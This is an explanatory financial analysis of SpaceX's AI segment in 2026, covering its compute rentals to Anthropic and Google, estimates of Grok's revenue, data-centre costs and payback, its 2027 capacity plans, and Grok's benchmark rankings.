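
The segment combines several businesses that have little in common except their history:

- **Compute rentals** to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers such as Reflection AI.
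- **Grok**, including subscriptions and fees from companies that build on the model.
- **Subscriptions to X.** ICTbusiness groups these with Grok's in explaining the segment's growth.
- **Advertising**, mostly on X.
- **Data licensing**, under which other companies pay for access to posts on X.
- **Cursor**, the coding tool, since August 14.

According to EconoTimes, SpaceX split the segment's third-quarter revenue into only two categories, advertising ($538 million) and "solutions and infrastructure" ($7.022 billion). The second category combines Anthropic's rent with Grok subscriptions, so it doesn't show how much came from each. SpaceX said that greater use of Grok had contributed to the growth, after new cloud agreements and the Cursor purchase, but did not say how much.

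Even a complete breakdown of SpaceX's revenue would not fully settle how much comes from Grok, because that depends partly on the definition. Grok is built into X, so it may attract users who then see advertisements. Cursor's customers may use SpaceX's own models, in which case some of Cursor's revenue arguably should be credited to those models. The estimates below use a narrow definition, followed by a check of whether a broader one would change the conclusion.

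### Do rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue?

The claim probably comes from treating the whole AI segment as a rental business. The segment brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, 52% of the company's revenue, and many reports on it focused on its deals with Anthropic and Google.

Without Cursor's $608 million, $6.95 billion remains, or 48% of company revenue. The claim is therefore wrong, because rentals would make up less than half of company revenue even if they accounted for all of the remainder.

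SpaceX's own breakdown lowers the limit on rental income further. Subtracting advertising, which is not rental income either, leaves $6.41 billion, or 44%. Rentals would reach that figure only if Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing had earned nothing. For the first nine months of the year, the same method gives a lower maximum of about 30%, because the rentals began only in May.

SpaceX's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic alone accounts for about $3.5 billion of that, or roughly half.

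### Estimating the rentals

In the second quarter, SpaceX's AI segment earned $1.6 billion from renting out computing power under cloud agreements. The segment's other businesses at the time, which were advertising, Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing, earned about $960 million combined.

If those businesses earned the same amount in the third quarter, rentals brought in about $6.0 billion ($7.56 billion minus $608 million for Cursor and $960 million for the rest), or 41% of company revenue.

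Assuming no growth is probably too pessimistic about Grok. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July and reported greater use of the model. The non-rental businesses had also grown by about 17% between the first and second quarters, from $818 million to $960 million. Another 17% would bring them to about $1.13 billion and reduce the rental estimate to $5.8 billion, so the assumption has little effect on the result.

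Anthropic's payments provide a separate check. Stanciuc attributes 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion, to Anthropic, the filing's "Customer B". The rentals must therefore have earned between $5.0 billion and $6.4 billion. If they earned the estimated $6.0 billion, Google and the smaller customers paid a little under $1 billion of it.

That is plausible for Google, which was still paying a reduced fee. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026) reports that only two customers each supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter. The second, at 16.6%, cannot be Google because it had supplied about a fifth of revenue in 2025, before the rentals began. It may be several government agencies counted together. Google must therefore have supplied less than 10%, or $1.46 billion, compared with the $2.76 billion it would owe for a quarter at the full rate.

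The estimate can be broken down as follows:

| Third-quarter AI revenue | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.03 billion | Share of company revenue |
| Google and smaller rental customers | $0.96 billion | Estimate |
| Cursor, from August 14 | $0.61 billion | Reported |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | Reported |
| Grok, X subscriptions, data licensing and other | $0.42 billion | Estimate |

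The same approach gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic paid at the start. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) attributes 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or $1.52 billion, to "Customer B". Spread over May and June, that is about $760 million a month, roughly 60% of the full fee that began in July. Anthropic therefore supplied nearly all of that quarter's rental income.

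### How much does Grok earn?

The last row of the table, $420 million, is the closest available estimate of Grok's revenue, but it is probably too high because it includes X subscriptions and data licensing. If the non-rental businesses grew by 17%, the figure would be about $590 million. Rentals therefore earned between 10 and 14 times as much as Grok and these other items combined.

The least certain figure is how much Google paid while its chips were coming online. If SpaceX delivered most of them late in September, Google paid little for the quarter, and more of the remaining revenue must have come from Grok. Even then, Grok earned less than $1.39 billion. That is what remains of "solutions and infrastructure" after subtracting Anthropic and Cursor, and it also includes X subscriptions, data licensing, Google and every smaller tenant. Anthropic alone paid more than 3.6 times the most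 Grok could have earned.

This supports the claim Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst, made to the *New York Times* that SpaceX was earning far more from rentals than from Grok. His claim holds for revenue even under a generous definition of SpaceX's own AI products. Adding revenue from Cursor and all the advertising on X to the $420 million gives about $1.57 billion, roughly a quarter of the rental estimate.

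Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX bought, will narrow the gap somewhat. It earned its $608 million in about seven weeks, and at that pace it would earn nearly $1.2 billion in a full quarter. It is probably now the largest of SpaceX's own AI products by revenue, well ahead of Grok, which the company spent three years building.

### Why is the profit on rentals unknown?

The AI segment's operating income was less than 6% of its revenue in the third quarter. The segment's costs include the engineers and computing power used to develop Grok, so the low margin doesn't necessarily mean that renting out chips is a poor business. Rentals could be very profitable, with most of that profit spent on Grok, or they could be mediocre and Grok much cheaper to develop.

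If rentals brought in $6.0 billion and half of that was profit, they made $3.0 billion, and the rest of the segment must have lost about $2.6 billion to leave an overall profit of $431 million. If only a fifth was profit, rentals made $1.2 billion and the rest of the segment lost about $770 million. Nothing SpaceX has published rules out either case.

Comparing the third quarter with the first, before the Anthropic deal, gives a rough estimate of the profit from rentals. The segment lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter. If its other businesses lost as much in the third, the rentals made a profit of about $2.9 billion, nearly half of their estimated revenue.

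The $2.9 billion from this comparison could be too high or too low. Some of the first-quarter loss was the cost of chips that Anthropic later rented. That cost now belongs to the rentals, so the other businesses' losses should have shrunk, which would make the figure too high. But SpaceX may have spent more on Grok by the third quarter, which would make it too low. Cursor's profit or loss, which SpaceX has not published separately, could move the figure either way.

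There is also more than one sensible way to calculate the profit. If a chip bought for Grok was sitting idle, SpaceX was already bearing its depreciation, so renting it out added a lot of income and little cost beyond electricity. If SpaceX bought the chip for a tenant, the rent has to cover the whole purchase price. Anthropic's original deal included many idle Grok chips, but the additions since then are probably mostly chips bought for tenants. The early results could therefore make the rentals look more profitable than they will be later.

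SpaceX does not have to report rentals and Grok separately as long as it manages them as one business. American accounting rules base a company's reported segments on how its chief decision-maker allocates money, as The Primer Desk explains in an analysis of SpaceX's second-quarter filing. SpaceX says that this person is Musk and that he judges three units, Space, Connectivity and AI, by their operating income. Musk has told engineers to increase revenue per GPU, which suggests that SpaceX keeps more detailed figures internally, at least for revenue.

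Some coverage measures profit by adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest, tax and certain other costs. By this measure, the AI segment made $1.15 billion in the second quarter, when it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion for the whole company in the third quarter, more than three times its operating income. Chips are a major cost of renting out computing power, so leaving out their depreciation makes a rental business look much more profitable than it is.

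### What would the full fees add?

Google began paying its full fee in October, and Anthropic expects to pay a larger fee from December, so the third-quarter accounts include neither. At those rates, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter and Google $2.76 billion, about $12.1 billion in total. That is twice the estimate for the third quarter and more than the whole AI segment earned in that quarter.

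If everything else stayed the same, the extra $6.1 billion or so would raise SpaceX's quarterly revenue to about $20.6 billion. The two rentals would bring in 58% of that, so the claim that rentals bring in more than half would be true. The claim could become roughly true in the fourth quarter, depending on how quickly Anthropic's fee rose in October and November.

These contracts are also central to SpaceX's target of a $100 billion annual run rate by December. A run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Fortune reports that in August SpaceX's chief financial officer said the cloud contracts and Cursor put the target within reach. The two tenants' full fees come to about $48 billion a year, nearly half the target. But that revenue may not last a full year after December, because both tenants can leave in the first half of 2027.

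The added revenue will not all be profit, because SpaceX has been installing more chips to earn it, and their depreciation and electricity costs will rise along with the fees. According to EconoTimes, the segment's costs were already $4.6 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, mainly because SpaceX was building computing capacity.

### How much does SpaceX depend on Anthropic?

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue rose from zero in the first quarter to 19.5% in the second and 34.5% in the third. Anthropic overtook the US government, long SpaceX's largest customer. 杨 reports that Musk expects NASA to provide less than 5% of SpaceX's revenue in 2026. If Anthropic and Google paid their full fees and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic's share would reach about 45% and Google's about 13%.

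SpaceX's assurance to regulators that it could easily find another tenant for the chips Anthropic rents was more convincing before the deal grew. From December, a replacement would have to pay $3.1 billion a month, and few companies could. SpaceX might find several smaller tenants instead, but signing them would probably take time, and some of the chips could be idle in the meantime.

The known tenants are also all in the same industry. EconoTimes reports that Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside technology to pay for AI products. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. The rentals depend on them indirectly, because Anthropic can keep paying only if its customers or investors provide the money. A slowdown in demand for AI could therefore hurt several tenants at once, just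 when SpaceX needed to replace one.

According to Stanciuc, Musk has argued that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out AI chips because it also has Starlink and its launch business. Those two businesses brought in $7.0 billion in the third quarter and would still be there if Anthropic left. They made up 48% of the company's revenue, but the same $7.0 billion would be about a third if SpaceX were receiving the full rental fees.

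## Do the rentals pay for the data centres?

At the price Google pays, rent would cover the cost of a new SpaceX data centre in about six months. At a more ordinary market price, it would take four and a half years or longer, nearly the whole working life of the chips. Whether the rentals pay for the data centres therefore depends mostly on how long today's high prices last, and SpaceX's contracts guarantee those prices for only a few months.

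So far SpaceX has spent far more on its AI business than the rentals have brought in. Between 2023 and the end of September 2026, it spent about $59 billion on long-lived assets for that business and collected roughly $7.6 billion from the rentals.

### What does a gigawatt cost?

Chips and the machines around them make up most of a data centre's cost. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the neocloud Nscale has committed about $28 million per megawatt for equipment, and that its Monarch project costs about $37 million per megawatt in total. The remaining quarter or so goes mainly to buildings, cooling and electrical systems.

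Cape Fear Advisors gives a low and a high estimate of SpaceX's AI spending per unit of capacity. The low estimate divides the least SpaceX expects to spend on AI in the fourth quarter by the most capacity it expects to add. The high estimate divides all of its AI capital expenditure by the capacity it had at the end of September. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, use a higher round figure for the capacity SpaceX plans to build next year. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres.

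| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low | $22.5 billion |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high | $34.5 billion |
| Nscale's Monarch project, for comparison | About $37 billion |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, for 2027 | $50 billion |

The low estimate is probably too low, because SpaceX's unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and in the first half of the year it obtained $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and other financing not counted in its capital expenditure. The high estimate is too high for the capacity already running, because some of the money went into sites still under construction.

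SpaceX measures its capacity as "nameplate compute", the power its installed GPUs and their servers can draw. The measure leaves out cooling and electrical losses, so a site needs more electricity than its nameplate figure. The measure also counts every installed chip, whether or not a customer is paying for it.

### Did Colossus II really cost $2.7 million per megawatt?

A far lower figure appeared in May. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. It combined this with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX would recover its spending in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the true cost were double. (Half of 2.2 is 1.1, so even on these assumptions it would take slightly more than a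 month.)

The $2.7 million almost certainly excludes the chips. One megawatt powers at least 500 of SpaceX's GPUs, so that is at most $5,400 per GPU, but Nvidia's AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The benchmark must exclude them too, because four times $2.7 million is about $11 million, less than half of what Nscale spends per megawatt on equipment alone.

SpaceX's accounts support the same conclusion. By the end of March 2026 the company had spent $26.5 billion on AI capital expenditure and had about 1 gigawatt of capacity, or about $26.5 million per megawatt. The May 7 draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still says that Colossus II was much cheaper than the benchmark, but no longer gives the number. It refers to "data center construction costs", which normally means the building with its power and cooling systems.

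Including the chips makes a big difference. Morningstar's arithmetic implies that Anthropic was renting about 500 megawatts. At the two Cape Fear estimates, that much capacity would cost $11 billion to $17 billion. That equals 9 to 14 months of Anthropic's original fee, before running costs.

The deleted figure is still a sign that SpaceX builds cheaply. If the benchmark is comparable, the company saved about $8 billion per gigawatt on construction. But the first Colossus II clusters went into an existing building, and the savings may be smaller at sites without one.

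### Depreciation, interest and electricity

SpaceX has to earn back the price of its chips before they become obsolete. Live in the Future's *SpaceX Spent 236% of Its Revenue on CapEx Last Quarter* assumes they last five years, so second-quarter AI spending alone adds about $3.2 billion to yearly depreciation. On the same assumption, SpaceX's expected AI spending from April to December 2026 would add $12 billion to $13 billion a year. Anthropic and Google's full fees, about $48 billion a year, would easily cover this depreciation.

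Five years is a guess about both the market and the hardware. A chip can keep working and still lose most of its value, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Where power is scarce, an owner may want to replace old chips early. On SpaceX's August earnings call, Musk said AI models are becoming so much more efficient that even an H100 might one day do work comparable to a human engineer's. That would make old chips more useful and might extend their lives, but new chips would benefit from the same improvements, so the rent on an H100 could still fall.

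Interest is a smaller cost, at about $1.5 billion a year on the $25 billion SpaceX borrowed through bonds at an average rate of 5.855%. The bonds run for 11.7 years on average, more than twice the assumed life of a GPU, so SpaceX could still be paying for GPUs several years after it has scrapped them.

Electricity costs even less. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an illustrative price of $80 each. Cooling might bring the total close to $1 billion. SpaceX generates much of its own power, and *SpaceX's $2.8 Billion Bet on Natural Gas for AI Data Centers* (Miller, 2026) reports that it planned to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years. That is less than a fifth of what it spent on AI in the second quarter of 2026. Power limits the business mainly because it is slow to obtain, and a delay of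 a few months can cost more in lost rent than a year's electricity.

### How much rent does a gigawatt earn?

Prices for the same capacity vary widely. In the table, the rows for SpaceX's two contracts use an assumed figure of 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, and the other two rows come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Deal or estimate | Per GPU per hour | Per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
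| Conservative market price, August 2026 | $3 | $12 billion |
| Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI | About $3.50 | $14 billion |
| Anthropic's June terms | $5.30 | $23 billion |
| Google's contract | $11.50 | $50 billion |

Anthropic's older chips draw less power than newer models, so its rent per gigawatt was probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the gap to speed. SpaceX can deliver a very large block of chips within three to five months, which few competitors can match, and it charges what that speed is worth to the customer instead of adding a margin to its costs. Economists would call much of the difference a scarcity rent, which is income above cost that lasts only while supply cannot catch up with demand.

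Supply has caught up with demand before. In 2023, when AI companies could not get enough H100s, renting one typically cost between $4 and $8 an hour. By 2025 the price had fallen to between $2 and $3, as Nvidia produced more chips and more companies began renting them out. A data centre that opened in 2023 was therefore earning less than half as much rent per chip about two years later.

Demand exceeded supply again by 2026, though it is hard to say how far prices rose. The $3 price in the table is for the GB300, a much faster chip than the H100, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. SpaceX's price per GPU more than doubled between its May deal with Anthropic and its June deal with Google, but that may also reflect newer chips.

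Musk expects prices to keep rising. He told investors in August that memory was the main bottleneck, with production growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. That gap is a good reason to expect high prices for some time, but a lot of new capacity is coming. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 10 gigawatts of capacity that Microsoft contracted for in the first seven months of 2026, most of it due in late 2027 and 2028. SpaceX plans to add about as much in 2027. If both succeed, the shortage that supports SpaceX's prices could ease well before the current contracts end in 2029.

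### How long does payback take?

A simple formula gives the number of years before rent covers the original cost:

**Payback = construction cost ÷ (full annual rent × share of capacity rented − annual running costs)**

The costs and rents below come from the estimates above. The shares rented and the running costs are assumptions, since SpaceX does not publish them.

| Per gigawatt | Favourable | Unfavourable |
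|---|---|---|
| Cost, including chips | $22.5 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Annual rent if full | $50 billion | $12 billion |
| Share rented | 90% | 80% |
| Annual running costs | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| **Payback** | **6 months** | **4.5 years** |
| Payback including interest | 6 months | 6.2 years |
| Yearly result after interest and depreciation | $38 billion profit | $1.3 billion loss |

(Interest is at 5.855% on the full cost, and depreciation is over five years.)

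Most of the difference in payback time comes from the rent. Even with the higher cost and empty racks of the unfavourable case, a data centre rented at Google's price would pay for itself in 11 months. At Anthropic's June price, a fully rented gigawatt would pay for itself in 12 to 20 months.

SpaceX's data centres as a whole earn much less per gigawatt than a fully rented one would. The estimated $6 billion of third-quarter rentals is equivalent to $24 billion a year, or $14 billion for each of the 1.7 gigawatts. The figure is low because SpaceX uses some of the chips itself and some tenants were still paying reduced fees, and it will rise considerably once they pay in full. By the end of December SpaceX will have spent about $90 billion on AI, which $48 billion a year from Anthropic and Google would repay in a little under two years, before running costs. The $90 billion includes the chips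 used for Grok, so this calculation understates the return on the rented ones.

### Is payback in under a year realistic?

Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told investors on SpaceX's August call that new spending on computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. He said the money came back so quickly that the spending was almost like an ordinary cost of sales. Musk guessed that Nvidia's coming Rubin chips would bring in $30 billion to $50 billion a year for each gigawatt of power.

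At the two Cape Fear cost estimates, a fully rented data centre needs to earn between $5.40 and $8.30 per GPU-hour to pay for itself in a year. Google's price of $11.50 is well above that range, and Anthropic's original price of $5.30 is just below it. Johnsen's claim is therefore believable for contracts at Google's price, and he limited it to new spending at current prices.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also say that SpaceX will recover its costs in under a year for 2027, but this is harder to believe because their own numbers give a longer payback. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and earns $30 billion to $50 billion a year in rent, SpaceX would need 12 to 20 months to recover the building cost, even with no running costs.

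The tenant also has to stay long enough to cover the cost. If Google leaves at the first opportunity, around April 1, 2027, it will have paid $5.5 billion at the full rate, plus reduced fees before October. The 110,000 GPUs it rents take up about 0.22 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost between $5.0 billion and $7.6 billion to build. Google's guaranteed payments would therefore cover most, and possibly all, of the cost of the chips, which greatly reduces the risk of such a short contract. SpaceX would then own nearly new GPUs that it had largely paid off.

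### Can SpaceX build 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027?

SpaceX's spending has repeatedly exceeded expectations. In the second quarter, the company made $18.4 billion of capital expenditures, including $15.8 billion on AI. Analysts had expected a total of $13.2 billion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk delivers 'totally nuts' plan for moon robots* (2026). The shares fell after the results. The Information calculated that the company burned $16 billion of cash that quarter, twice its revenue.

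Johnsen said in August that spending in the next two quarters would be similar. Third-quarter spending was similar, at $19.6 billion, but in October SpaceX raised its forecast for the fourth quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion, about as much as it had spent in the previous two quarters combined.

SpaceX's capacity targets have grown too. In August Musk expected to end 2027 closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. On October 20 he said he would be surprised by anything less than 13. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and Johnsen expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Reaching 13 would then mean adding at least 10 gigawatts in 2027.

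Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, think SpaceX can carry out the plan. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, they counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. They compare the plan to building, in a year and a half, every data centre Google has built since 1999. Their best evidence is how fast SpaceX has built recently. One new building in Memphis, with room for 450 to 500 megawatts, took about five months, and the power plant in Southaven grew from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July.

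SemiAnalysis sells data on these sites to the industry, and both of its articles advertise its products. A bigger building boom is good for that business, which is some reason for caution about its forecasts. But other people can use satellite images to check its specific claims about buildings, and it told its clients about a very large SpaceX order for 2027 six weeks before Musk mentioned his plans in public.

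A site that SemiAnalysis has identified may still be months away from having power or chips. SpaceX added only 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter. On the October call, it said it was bringing about 200,000 GB300 chips online each month, which Cape Fear Advisors converts to 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts. A full year at that pace would add 3.4 to 5.3 gigawatts, so SpaceX would have to add capacity two to three times faster throughout 2027.

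Nvidia would also have to supply the chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's purchases would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16%. Musk told investors that SpaceX would receive a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, but other buyers want them too.

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, and possibly as much as $362 billion. Sceptics often cite the cost as a reason to doubt the plan, but SemiAnalysis, which is optimistic about it, assumes an even higher cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. The two sides disagree about whether SpaceX can raise that much.

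Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the money to come from Nvidia and from rent. Nvidia could lend to SpaceX or let it pay later, which they think explains why Musk promised in August to use only Nvidia chips. They forecast that rental income will reach an annual rate of about $300 billion by the end of 2027, even if SpaceX keeps half of its new capacity for Grok and Cursor. The forecast depends on tenants paying up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At the ordinary price of $12 billion per gigawatt, renting out 5 new gigawatts would bring in only $60 billion a year.

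Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reported in October that Musk had confirmed a $40 billion loan to buy chips due in the first half of 2027. That loan, the $100 billion of cash and securities SpaceX held in June and a full year of fees from Anthropic and Google add up to $188 billion, less than the lowest estimate of its spending in 2027. SpaceX will also have spent $55 billion to $60 billion in the second half of 2026. Income from Starlink and its other businesses probably won't fill the gap without much more borrowing or a sale of shares.

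SpaceX will probably grow very fast and still miss its 13-gigawatt target. In August, Musk himself allowed for delays to about a quarter of the power projects. Missing the target might even help SpaceX's finances, since the company could slow its spending if rents began to fall.

SpaceX also plans to put data centres in orbit, and Musk said in August that it would begin launching AI satellites in 2027. They are unlikely to affect the rentals before the current contracts end. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reports that American regulators have asked for comments on a proposal for up to a million satellites but have not approved it. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect computing in space to cost more than computing on the ground until the late 2030s, although they think it could become viable sooner.

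### What happens if Anthropic leaves?

Suppose Anthropic gives notice on both of its agreements as soon as it can and is gone by the end of May 2027. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month, but most of its costs would continue:

| Item | Amount | Would it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fee | $37.2 billion a year | Yes |
| Interest on the $25 billion of bonds | $1.5 billion a year | No |
| Interest on the $40 billion for GPUs, if the rate is similar | $2.3 billion a year | No |
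| Depreciation on AI spending from April to December 2026 | $12–13 billion a year | No |
| Expansion in 2027, lowest estimate | $225 billion | Only in part |

The chips that SpaceX financed with the $40 billion are due in the first half of 2027, so new GPUs would arrive just as Anthropic handed back hundreds of thousands of old ones. The Primer Desk points out that customers can leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX cannot cancel its capital commitments.

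SpaceX's loss would depend on how soon another company rented the chips, and at what price. If one took them all immediately at the same price, SpaceX would lose almost nothing. Each month the chips went unrented would cost it another $3.1 billion. Microsoft is the most obvious candidate to rent them, because most of the capacity it has contracted for elsewhere will not be ready until late 2027 or 2028.

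A lower price is a bigger danger to SpaceX than a short gap between tenants. Anthropic may be renting between 545,000 and 805,000 GPUs by December, depending on what it pays for its newer chips. At $3 an hour each, these would earn $14 billion to $21 billion a year, so SpaceX would lose $16 billion to $23 billion a year even with every chip rented. A lower price is also more likely than a short gap, because Anthropic has most reason to leave when it can get the same computing power for less elsewhere, and other tenants could then do the same.

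SpaceX would probably survive this easily. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion in operating income in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $9.5 billion, which is more than twice the $3.8 billion of interest in the table. The expansion would be at greater risk. Losing Anthropic from June would remove nearly $22 billion of expected revenue from 2027, and lenders would be less willing to finance new data centres after the largest tenant had left the existing ones.

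The notice period can also help SpaceX. If prices rise, the company can end an agreement and charge the next customer more, or demand a higher fee from the current one. But because SpaceX has large fixed debts, falling prices are a greater risk to it than rising prices are to its customers, especially while it is still building data centres.

SpaceX could instead use the chips itself, as Musk has said it would gladly do. To match Anthropic's fee, the chips would have to bring in $9.3 billion a quarter. Grok, X subscriptions, data licensing and Cursor together earned about $1 billion in the third quarter.

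## Why did Grok fall behind, and is SpaceX still competing?

By late 2026 Grok was well behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, after almost catching up with them in August. The best-supported explanations are that xAI left much of its computing power idle, was late to coding tools, and still hasn't released the very large models Musk has promised since 2025. SpaceX has closed two side projects but still spends heavily on the main Grok model.

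### Where does Grok rank now?

The newest finished version is Grok 4.7, which SpaceX released on September 21. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 35 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*SpaceXAI*). The scores of the four leading models come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

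| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Highest |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | About 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 35 |

(The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is its predecessor's 57 plus a reported gain of 5. The scores for Kimi and Haiku are from October.)

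Haiku is Anthropic's small, low-cost model, so SpaceX's best model is roughly level with one of its tenant's cheapest.

Grok does better at long office tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of such work, Grok 4.7 had a rating of 1638 in October, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1609, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1812. These are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often each will win a comparison. On the usual Elo scale, Grok would win about 27% of comparisons with Sonnet and 54% with Gemini.

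Low prices used to make up for some of Grok's weaknesses. In August Sonali Basak, an investment strategist at iCapital, told Axios that a company could succeed without having the best and most expensive model. Grok cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 57 on the index, for $2 and $10. When Artificial Analysis compared scores with the cost of completing a task, the best-value models all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

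Grok also has relatively few paying customers. Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing together probably earned $420 million to $590 million in the third quarter. Grok's standard subscription cost $30 a month in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. If all that revenue had come from $30 subscriptions, Grok would have had 4.7 million to 6.6 million subscribers. The number paying full price is probably much lower, because some of the money came from other products. Many more people use Grok for free on X.

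### How did Grok catch up and fall back again?

Grok 4 led an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index when it launched in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, its successor, Grok 4.3, ranked just above Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). Grok had fallen behind before SpaceX rented any chips to Anthropic, so the rentals can't have caused the original lag.

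SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on July 8. Musk called it an "Opus-class model", comparing it to what had until recently been Anthropic's top model family. The next day he conceded that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and, according to Zimmermann, predicted that it would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon". He still expected to overtake the leaders eventually.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that this was a 23-point improvement over Grok 4.3 in about three and a half months. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX as back among the elite, but quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who didn't think it had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies also had stronger unreleased models.

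The gap then reopened, partly because rivals moved faster. Between August and mid-November, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, Anthropic went from Opus 5 to 5.5 and from Fable 5 to 5.2, and Google released several versions of Gemini 4. SpaceX's only new flagship in that time was Grok 4.7, which scores four points higher than Grok 4.6 on the current index.

The index also became harder in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt it with new tests and, for the first time, based most of it on private questions or answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, the model now scores 31, compared with a median of 43 for models that cost more than $1 per million tokens. Its earlier score of 61 was on a different scale, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

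The new index may somewhat understate Grok's abilities, because the October changes removed GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which only Claude Opus 5 had beaten Grok 4.6. SpaceX may also have tuned Grok to well-known public tests, but this is conjecture, and Grok's good results on AA-Briefcase, a private test, are evidence against it.

A simpler explanation is that Grok was already weaker on the hardest tasks, and the old index gave them too little weight. SpaceX's own results from August fit this, as published in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026):

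| Test | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work in a command line) | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The August "tie" held on average, but Grok's relative performance varied widely between tests. Grok was competitive on CursorBench and clearly ahead in legal work, but it completed about a quarter fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than either rival.

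### Did SpaceX waste its computing power?

Owning chips improves a model only if engineers use them well, and xAI probably didn't. Unnamed people said it used less than half of the first Colossus site in 2025. SpaceX later rented the whole site to Anthropic and continued developing Grok at Colossus II, which supports their claim.

The training software also seems to have been a problem. Musk said in December that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting it from scratch, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The new version covers training, inference and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. It is written in C and C++, which give engineers close control over the hardware. SpaceX brought in people who had worked on software for Starlink and the Starship rocket.

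The old software probably didn't work well, since the company spent so long replacing it. Musk expects new models to benefit gradually, so most of the improvement may still be to come. The size of the problem is unknown because SpaceX has not published a before-and-after measurement.

Chips may also have sat idle because xAI lacked good training data or enough researchers with promising experiments to keep a hundred thousand GPUs busy. If so, more efficient software would only have left it with more idle machines.

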